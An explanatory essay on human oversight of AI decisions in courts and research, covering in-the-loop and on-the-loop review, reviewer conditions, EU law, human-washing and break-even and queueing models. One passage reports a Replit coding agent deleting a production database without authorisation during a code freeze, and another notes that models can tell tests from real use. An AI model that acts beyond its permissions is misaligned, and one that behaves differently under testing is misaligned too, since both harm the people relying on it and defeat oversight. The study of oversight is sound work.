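# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI Decisions in Fast-Changing Domains

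## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI system's decisions and can approve, change or stop them. Laws, company policies and the makers of AI systems all call for it, mostly under the name "human in the loop". The phrase seems to come from diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which signals ran from a sensor to a controller and back to the machine, with a person somewhere on the circuit. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase now means very little. A system that scores loan applications has no such circuit, and in everyday English a colleague who is "in the loop" merely knows what is going on. This vagueness invites an abuse they call human-washing, in which a company points to a nominal reviewer to make an automated process look acceptable.

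A hypothetical but plausible example, an AI-drafted bail ruling, can illustrate the possible ways to keep a human in the loop. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave half a dozen civil judges a tool called Learned Hand, which summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. Judges must review and edit each draft before adopting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The court's contract also includes a roadmap for testing the tool in criminal divisions, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Suppose such a system reads the arrest report and the defendant's record, then drafts an order releasing the defendant on condition of weekly visits to a supervising officer.

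With a human in the loop, the AI system's order takes effect only if a judge approves it, and the judge can write a different one instead. With a human on the loop, the order takes effect automatically at a set time, say five o'clock, but a duty judge monitors the orders on a screen and can stop any of them before then. In a third, looser arrangement, no judge sees the order before it takes effect. The court sets the goals beforehand, perhaps with a list of charges on which the system may never release anyone, and a judge audits a sample of past orders once a month.

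Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. If a judge acting as a gate does nothing, the defendant stays in jail without an order, but if she is a switch, he is released on the system's terms. Delay alone doesn't turn either arrangement into an audit. If the court holds the day's orders until a judge reads them in the evening, she can still change each one before it takes effect. An auditor's findings change the rules for later defendants but don't help a man the system has already wrongly kept in jail. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adds in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that errors in cases outside an audit's sample may go unnoticed.

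Baum and Laux reject ranking these arrangements with the gate as the safest, and they seem right. A judge who signs forty draft orders an hour without reading them is a gate, since no order goes out without her, but she protects nobody. A duty judge with the case file, the training and the habit of stopping bad orders may protect defendants better, even though the system could run without her.

The labels also apply to each decision rather than to the person. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, the driver of an autonomous car is in the loop for lane changes, because she confirms each one, and on the loop for the route, because she can overrule the car's choice. She cannot intervene in an emergency stop, though she may be able to set in advance how readily the brakes trigger.

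Which arrangement is practical depends largely on how much time there is between decisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval for discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and human supervision where a person may decide too slowly. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected people to move onto the loop as confidence in the systems grows. The exception was a defence-surveillance project in a country where the law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, however capable the system becomes.

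### Reviewing a decision, or getting help with one

In the bail example, the judge responds to a decision the AI system has already drafted. Other judges decide before using AI. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who, in areas of law he knows particularly well, sometimes reaches his judgment first and then has an AI tool draft the ruling. The order matters to people who appear in court. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a human clerk wrote it.

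Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that researchers have lumped review and assistance together. Their example of review is a video recommender whose bad picks a person corrects. Their example of assistance is a physician who prescribes steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury and gets a prompt to reconsider. Take the AI system away from the physician and she still treats the knee; take it away from the recommender and nothing remains to review. (Confusingly, they keep "human in the loop" for review only. A judge who consults a risk score before sentencing is in the loop for Baum and Laux, and not for Natarajan and colleagues.)

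Assistance and review have to be tested differently. A trial in which judges receive a risk score tests assistance. The natural comparison is the same judges without the score, and the typical failure is that they rely on it too much. A test of review needs the AI system running alone as its comparison, and the typical failure is a system error that the reviewer misses. Much of the research cited on human oversight is about assistance. It applies partly to review, because both kinds of study show whether people notice a bad suggestion. But a judge who has to reach a decision anyway will probably think harder about the case than someone who only has to click "approve".

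In practice, people who are meant to make decisions with a tool's help can end up mostly reviewing its recommendations. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody, but the EDPS notes that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. It advises organisations to treat a support tool as automated wherever people rely on it that heavily. People make even fewer of the decisions when they oversee agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes this as a mixed mode in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle the exceptions.

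### What makes a domain dynamic

A dynamic domain is a field in which decisions come fast, facts or rules change, or cases arise that have no settled answer. These features often occur together, but each makes a reviewer's job harder in a different way.

Courts often move quickly because their calendars are crowded. Davis Vanguard's *Yolo County Judge Flags AI-Generated Language in Court Document* (2026) describes a progress hearing in a California criminal case that lasted only a few minutes. The prosecutor, who had received a treatment provider's report on the accused shortly beforehand, spotted the sentence "Here's a polished professional version" in it, apparently left over from an AI writing tool. An invented attendance record in good prose would presumably have been much harder to catch in the time available. In research, an agent can propose, code and run experiments overnight, leaving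 the scientist with a log longer than she can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents in general produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

A decision that was correct when someone drafted it can become outdated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reprints a Michigan ruling on a man in immigration detention who had challenged the automatic stay of his $35,000 bond. While the case was pending, the stay expired, the government said it would release him if he posted the bond, and the court dismissed the case as moot. A ruling drafted before the stay expired would have addressed a question the court no longer needed to decide. Rules can change too. California passed its Racial Justice Act in 2020, and CalMatters reports that the state's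 courts now face a wave of claims from people who believe racial bias tainted their conviction or sentence. In research, a corrected dataset or a rival's publication can turn a sensible next experiment into a waste of money. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an AI system's performance can degrade over time, so a reviewer's sense of when to trust it may also become outdated.

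Some decisions can't be checked against a known answer. The Michigan judge could look up a precedent that the government had cited. She found an unrelated opinion on commercial arbitration at that page, found no such case anywhere else, and concluded that generative AI had probably produced the citation. But nobody can look up whether a defendant should await trial at home, and if the court detains him, nobody learns whether he would have come back. A scientist who reviews an AI system's research proposal can likewise rerun the statistics, but she can't check in advance whether the idea deserves a year of work. As a simpler example, the EDPS notes that a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

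An emergency brake has to act fast, but its rules are stable and there is usually a clear right answer. A constitutional appeal may take years and have no standard answer to check against. A tax table changes slowly, once a year, and anyone can check the change. Hiring more reviewers helps when there are many checkable decisions, but it helps much less when the reviewers would disagree about the answer.

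### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough to see when she should), self-control (she is in charge of her own actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The EDPS took up the list in September 2025 but replaced self-control with "agency", which it explained as the ability to override the system when appropriate. This makes the condition quite similar to causal power.

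A human overseer lacks power when the stop button doesn't work, or when everybody ignores the person who presses it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or forbade this. Powerlessness may weaken the other conditions too. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash and less knowledgeable than participants who had one. This finding doesn't show whether they caught fewer errors.

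Reviewers need enough information to know when to doubt a score. The EDPS gives the example of the Basque Country, where courts use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and in some instances followed them uncritically.

Self-control can fail through exhaustion, drink or boredom. Sterz and colleagues count it as a failure of self-control when a monitoring job is so dull that a normal person can't help losing focus, which puts some of the blame on whoever designed the job. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Her lapse could be an example, though it could also be classed as bad intentions.

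Reviewers' intentions were the problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set targets for volume. The EDPS's interpretation is that staff had the necessary power and understanding, at least in theory, but the wrong goals. Anyone who uses an agent faces a milder version of this conflict. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user wants the task finished but is also the person who is supposed to slow it down.

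Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the conditions they list, because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning and nobody can use an override button that is available for a split second. In dynamic domains, time is arguably a condition of its own, since it runs out first when decisions speed up. A reviewer with authority, expertise and good will may be effective at ten cases a day and useless at a thousand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better interfaces, so they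 don't show how many errors people catch at that pace.

Even with enough time, a reviewer may not check a decision properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to miss what it leaves out, despite evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely with a system that usually works, because paying attention to something else is then reasonable. Automation bias can affect even the first case of the day. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention that builds up over many requests for approval, as when the user of an agent clicks through so many prompts that she stops looking at what she is approving.

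### When oversight counts as effective

A reviewer who meets all of these conditions is well placed to help but may not actually help. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the conditions, while the EDPS looks for a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues look for harms that become rarer or less severe. Defining effectiveness by results is better for weighing evidence. Oversight is effective if outcomes are better with the reviewer than without her, counting the errors she adds.

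Human oversight is effective only if it leads to better decisions than the same AI system would make alone. Suppose a judge reviews a hundred of a system's bail rulings, corrects six wrong ones and overturns eight right ones. If all the errors are equally serious, she has made the results worse, though a report that counted only her corrections would not show it. How accurate she must be to improve the results depends on how often the system errs by itself. Complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, is a more demanding standard, and oversight can be effective without meeting it.

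The test is hardest to apply where there are no known correct answers to check decisions against. A court can count how many of the defendants it released missed hearings, but it can't know how many of those it detained would have. To judge whether one set of bail rulings is better than another, someone must also decide how many days of needless detention are as bad as one missed hearing.

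## Why a human is asked to decide, and which rules require it

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine reasons why lawmakers might put a person into an automated process, and several, such as preserving jobs, have nothing to do with accuracy. A judge who makes a system's bail rulings slightly worse might still have a role, because the defendant may want a person to hear him and the public may want somebody to blame when a release goes wrong. The three law professors take no position on whether machines should decide, partly because, they say, they generally disagree with each other.

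Five arguments for human review matter most for courts and laboratories. Two, that people correct errors and that people handle unusual cases, fail if the reviewer is inaccurate. The other three are that someone must answer for a decision, that those affected are owed a human judgment, and that an irreversible act deserves a pause. These can hold even with a mediocre reviewer, though each requires something else of the reviewer.

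### Correcting errors

AI systems make mistakes, and a person may catch them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of these findings wrong, against 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The comparison isn't a clean test, because staff may have reviewed different kinds of cases, and a 44 percent error rate is still too high for good oversight.

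This argument holds only if the reviewer can tell the system's wrong decisions from its right ones well enough to correct more errors than she introduces. That is doubtful when the system is better at the task than she is. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who replaced the tool's diagnosis with her own whenever they differed would bring accuracy down to 80%. She would improve accuracy only if she knew when to overrule the tool, and laboratory studies suggest that people often don't.

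In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) criticizes the current legal impulse to require a human. She finds it puzzling, given the significant evidence she sees that automation works in health care, transport and other high-stakes fields. Her argument is strongest where someone has compared the system with the person it would replace. Even then, a system that performs well on average may still make a few terrible decisions that any attentive person would stop.

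### Handling cases unlike the past ones

An AI system that learned from past cases may make mistakes when a new case doesn't resemble them. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can adjust the estimate.

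Judges do something similar when they use their discretion. US sentencing guidelines don't cover every mitigating factor, so judges sometimes depart from them. In the bail example, a judge might know that the defendant has no car and that no bus runs to the supervising officer's building, so the defendant is bound to break a condition that requires weekly visits.

Judges can also change the rule itself. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, worries that translating judicial decisions into code could make the law harder to change and eventually reduce judges' legitimacy. A system trained on old bail rulings would tend to reproduce them. If judges approved most of its drafts, and developers trained the next system on the approved drafts, an outdated reading of the law could last a long time without anyone defending it.

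But every case is unusual in some respect, and Crootof and colleagues concede that a reviewer who tailors every decision loses the benefit of treating like cases alike and may add errors of her own. The argument for human review also assumes that she has information the system lacks. That is more plausible when the system is a risk score based on a dozen fields in a form than when it is a language model that has read the whole medical record, including the patient's religion.

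Another reason to have someone watch an AI system during use is that testing before release may miss dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that such testing has become less reliable because more models can now distinguish a test from real use. But the person watching will only help if she can recognise the behaviour that the testers missed.

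### Someone to answer for the decision

If a machine decides alone, everybody involved can blame the machine. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling supports the demand that someone be accountable, but it weakens the argument for a human reviewer, because the tribunal could hold the airline responsible without one.

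A reviewer can be held responsible for a decision without being especially accurate, since courts hold careless doctors responsible. But she needs real control over the decision. Crootof and colleagues say she may fairly take responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

Without those things, she may be there mainly to take the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. Here the human protects the technology, and the people who designed, bought or deployed it, by taking the blame.

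Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control by accident. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen realised it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

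*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) extends the complaint to UK and EU law. It argues that the causes of failure are often outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should account for this when assigning responsibility instead of making her a scapegoat. Adding a reviewer for accountability can therefore reduce accountability if it lets the people who made the important choices avoid responsibility.

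### A human judgment for the people affected

Some lawyers hold that a person facing a serious decision is owed a human judgment. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this view. The strong version holds that a machine deciding whether a man goes to jail treats him as an object, a collection of data, however accurate the machine is. The weak version holds that the human decision-maker matters because she can hear his side, consider his circumstances and give reasons that he can dispute.

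The weak version fits courts well, since a defendant can hardly appeal a ruling if he doesn't know why he lost. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* connects AI judging with the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. An AI system can write fluent reasons, but they may not describe how it reached its result. A judge who signs its draft doesn't automatically solve this. Crootof and colleagues warn that unless she understands the basis of the recommendation, her explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

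Opponents of the strong version include the law professor Tal Zarsky, who calls it "neo-Luddite". It also means that if a careless judge wrongly detains more people than the machine would, some defendants spend weeks in jail for the sake of their dignity, without being asked whether they want to.

The weak version is easier to accept, but it makes it less important that the reviewer is human. If what matters is getting a hearing and reasons, perhaps a machine could provide both. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in which ordinary people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave litigants a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. These findings concern perceived fairness, so someone who believes that defendants have a right to a human judge could accept all of them and keep that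 belief.

### A pause before irreversible acts

Asking a person to decide slows things down, which is sometimes useful. Li and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database without authorisation while code changes were prohibited. Mandatory approval just before the deletion would have given someone a chance to refuse it.

Li and colleagues also work out how far apart checks can be on a long task. Suppose each step has at least a probability *p* of being correct, given that all the earlier steps were. Then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. For example, if *p* is 0.95, this lower bound is about 51% after 13 steps and 49% after 14, so checking at least every 13 steps guarantees better than even odds that a run between checks has no errors. They also want a check before any action that can't be undone, because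 a step such as deleting a database could come before the next regular check.

A pause can help even if the reviewer is mediocre. While an order waits for the judge, a defence lawyer may call, or the missing page of the arrest report may turn up. But a timer would provide the same delay with less effort, so the case for a person still rests partly on her noticing something. Delay can also do harm, such as keeping a defendant in a cell while he waits for his release order. And if the system asks for approval at every step, fatigue will probably stop the reviewer from checking carefully at the few steps where a pause matters. The argument therefore supports a small number of checkpoints much better than it supports human approval of every step.

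### The same arguments in research

Choosing an experiment usually doesn't determine anyone's rights, so the argument that people are owed a human judgment is weak in research, except perhaps for trial volunteers. The other arguments for human decisions apply to varying degrees.

Li and colleagues argue that if an AI system is to serve human purposes, people or institutions must authorise its goals and any changes to them, even if machines do all the routine checking. This seems right, though it is close to being true by definition. It also supports less human involvement than the paper's title might suggest. A scientist or funder who chooses the research question, such as which disease to study, has set the goal, and the argument does not require her to approve each experiment that follows.

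Novelty is harder to judge from the paper alone, because it depends on what others have published. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that an invented reference can look exactly like a real one, and the two can be told apart only by searching the literature. They cite a finding that, early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist. A program can run these searches, so a scientist's judgment is more valuable for deciding whether a new result is interesting or went unstudied because the answer didn't matter. Experts often disagree about this, so it is hard to tell how accurate any reviewer is.

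The argument for pausing is strongest when the safety of an experiment is at stake. A laboratory can rerun a bad analysis, but it can't retrieve an organism that has escaped or undo an injury to a volunteer. Universities already have ethics and biosafety committees that review some experiments before they start. These committees put humans in the loop where mistakes are hardest to reverse and leave most daily work unreviewed.

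### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26(2) also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to competent people.

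For most systems, the Act requires that human oversight be possible, but not that a person approve each decision. Having a duty judge who can stop orders from her screen might therefore satisfy Article 14. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including the administration of justice. That entry covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete case. A tool that drafts bail rulings for a European court would very probably fall under it. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, goes further than Article 14 by saying that the final decision must remain a human activity.

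Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act therefore doesn't cover an agent built only to design chemistry experiments. A general-purpose agent doesn't gain the exemption just because a chemist uses it, but Article 14 may still not apply to it. That article covers only high-risk systems, and most agents count as AI systems under the Act without necessarily being high-risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

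The EU has postponed all the high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules will suit agents even once they apply. The Act assumes that a system stays roughly the same after release and that its risks are fairly stable, but developers build agents to adapt and to run largely without people.

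Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and they find the choice somewhat arbitrary, since reviewers have other biases too. They also see a mismatch, because the provider must make awareness possible but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a court from giving a judge forty drafts an hour. The rule will also be hard to enforce, because proving that a judge relied too heavily on a draft requires knowing what she should have decided, which nobody knows for many such decisions.

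An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a rejected loan applicant can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

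The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI decision systems to involve a person somewhere and so escape the rule, while outsiders learn almost nothing about what that person does. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the score implies.

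### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence doesn't show that they can. He argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look legitimate and letting agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Workload is one practical reason for poor oversight. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that reviewers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

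Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get a say. This would have been a good test for MIDAS. It suits dynamic domains less well, because an approval may no longer hold after the vendor updates the system or the law changes.

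Crootof and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices that algorithms are bad at context, adds a human who is good at it, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. In practice, the combination has problems of its own, such as the tiny steering notice on the McCain. They suspect many humans in the loop are currently there only to show that somebody has done something.

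Crootof and colleagues reply that lawmakers should first decide what the person is for. If she is there to hear the defendant, she needs time with him, and her record of spotting statistical errors doesn't matter. If she is there to stop a malfunctioning system, she needs a working stop control and regular practice. Lawmakers should then regulate the whole arrangement, including its design and the organisation around it, as Crootof and colleagues say has worked for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. This answers anyone who takes Green's evidence as a reason to remove people everywhere, but it doesn't justify a policy whose stated purpose is to catch errors, because such a policy still needs a reviewer who catches them.

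Another reply is that reviewers might do better under better conditions. In-Mind's article calls the oversight mandate in laws such as the AI Act "at best, empirically naïve", but it recommends clearer duties, training and workable conditions instead of repeal. That is reasonable, but anyone who proposes better conditions should have to show that they are enough, and Green could fairly ask for that evidence before the system goes into use.

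### Perceived fairness and human-washing

Courts depend on public acceptance, and people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether a human reviewer preserves that belief. In two experiments (N = 7,651), participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. The abstract for a University of Hong Kong talk on the study, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), adds that the experimenters randomly assigned participants to these versions. They also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly.

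Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer gave the case minimal scrutiny. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people considered AI judges less fair than human judges but viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

The reviewer's reassuring effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Perhaps people who distrust human judges are less reassured by seeing one, though the experiments don't establish this. The details of the racial difference are less certain than the main result. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) published an abstract of an earlier version, with over 4,800 observations, in which the fairness gap persisted among Black participants but was smaller than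 among White participants. The Hong Kong abstract instead focuses on Black participants rating the mixed procedure as less fair than White participants did.

The main finding is good news for a court that wants to use AI without losing public confidence. It supports an argument for legitimacy that doesn't depend on the reviewer's accuracy, since participants valued her presence without evidence that she improved the rulings. But they valued a brief review as much as a thorough one. So a court that cares only about appearances has no reason to pay for a thorough review, and a judge who signs forty drafts an hour would reassure the public as much as one who reads every file. Chen and colleagues call this danger human-washing. Wilson and colleagues use the same term and compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

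In-Mind's article suggests why people find a nominal reviewer reassuring. They assume that a doctor who oversees a diagnostic tool could explain the diagnosis, listen to an objection or take responsibility for a mistake. They may trust the oversight for these reasons even when the hospital has given the doctor no way to explain the tool's output and no authority to change it.

Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments rated descriptions of other people's cases. A defendant who spent a month in jail might feel quite differently if he later learned that the judge had looked at his file for twenty seconds. Courts could help defendants find this out by publishing how long judges spend on each draft and how often they change one, although a judge who changes many drafts may be making them worse.

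## What theory says about when review helps and when it falls behind

A judge who changes many of an AI system's drafts may improve them or make them worse. We can calculate which from how often the system is wrong and how well she tells its wrong decisions from its right ones.

### The break-even rule

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The reviewer's hit rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong decisions that she catches and corrects. Her false override rate, *f*, is the share of the system's right decisions that she changes to wrong ones. Out of all decisions, she removes errors from a share *e* × *h* and adds errors to a share (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

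*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the system's wrong decisions (*h*) and wrongly overrides 4% of its correct ones (*f*). If the system is wrong 10% of the time, she leaves 4% of all decisions uncorrected and wrongly overrides another 3.6%, so errors fall from 10% to 7.6%. If the system is wrong only 5% of the time, she leaves 2% uncorrected and wrongly overrides 3.8%, so errors rise from 5% to 5.8%. Review breaks even when the system's error rate, *e*, equals *f* / (*f* + *h*), which is 6.25% here.

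The judge is equally skilled in both cases, but with the better system she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that she might wrongly overturn. If a court kept the same judge through several software upgrades, her review could start causing more errors than it corrects without the court noticing.

This is too pessimistic if she can adjust how readily she intervenes. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem in signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that review other AI systems' work, explains the theory's two main quantities. Sensitivity is how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem she needs before rejecting work. Requiring more evidence lowers both *h* and *f*. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model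 of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for the best criterion, which depends on how common errors are, how sensitive she is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

In the usual version of the theory, the evidence for flawed and for sound decisions follows two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer in the example could then intervene on the better system only when she is quite sure. She would correct about 32% of its errors instead of 60%, but she would spoil only 0.7% of its right decisions. The error rate would fall from 5% to about 4%, a better result than if she kept catching 60% of the errors. To decide how sure she should be before intervening, she has to know roughly how often the system is wrong, and that changes with every update.

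### When some errors cost more than others

Whether review helps depends on how bad the errors are as well as how many there are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which would destroy something irreplaceable. A reviewer with the original rates stops six of the ten and wrongly blocks about 400 harmless actions. She greatly increases the number of errors, but she is still well worth having if a wrong block causes a minute's annoyance and a destroyed database means weeks of work. Leaving aside the time she spends, review is worthwhile here if a disaster is more than about 67 times as bad as a wrong block.

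In general, review reduces the total cost if

*e* × *h* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W* + *c*,

where *M* is the cost of a missed error, *W* is the cost of a wrong override and *c* is the cost of reviewing one decision. This supports a human checkpoint before irreversible acts, provided that a wrong refusal is cheap. In bail cases, neither mistake is cheap. A judge who wrongly overrides a release order puts a man in jail, and one who wrongly overrides a detention order may put somebody else in danger.

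High stakes alone don't justify review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads entries from financial documents. If an entry has probability *q* of being right, an error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and a reviewed entry is still wrong with probability *r*, then review pays only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. Suppose a review costs $3 and 2% of reviewed entries are still wrong. Review then pays for entries less than 95% likely to be right if an error costs $100, and for entries less than 97.7% likely to be right if an error costs $1,000. However expensive errors become, the limit stays below 98%, because beyond that point the reviewer leaves more errors than the software made.

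The two rules differ because the second treats all remaining errors as equally bad, whether the system or the reviewer made them. Review to catch rare disasters is worthwhile when the reviewer replaces a few terrible errors with many trivial ones. If her errors are as bad as the system's, she has to be more accurate than the system for review to help.

### How a review queue falls behind

Review capacity is the number of decisions a reviewer can check in a given time at a given level of care. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten cases an hour, or six minutes each on average. Cases can still pile up at times when fewer than ten arrive per hour on average, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others.

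In the standard model with random arrivals and random review times, the average delay between a case's arrival and the reviewer's decision, in hours, is one divided by the difference between her hourly capacity and the hourly arrival rate. If she can review ten cases an hour and eight arrive, the average delay is 30 minutes. If 9.5 arrive, an increase of less than a fifth, the average delay quadruples to two hours. At ten or more, the backlog keeps growing.

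Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*.

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *m* is the average review time, and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). With eight arrivals an hour, *ρ* is 0.8. In the standard model *v* is 1, so the wait is 24 minutes, and the six-minute review brings the total to 30. If every case took exactly six minutes, *v* would be zero and the wait would halve to 12 minutes.

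AI drafts can make this variation worse. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a person needs about an hour to do a task by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes her half an hour, but in 15% of drafts she misses an error that comes back later as repair work. The AI route averages 51 minutes per task, but when tasks arrive at or below about 0.76 an hour, they wait longer than if she did everything by hand, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why average time saved isn't enough to tell whether the queue got shorter.

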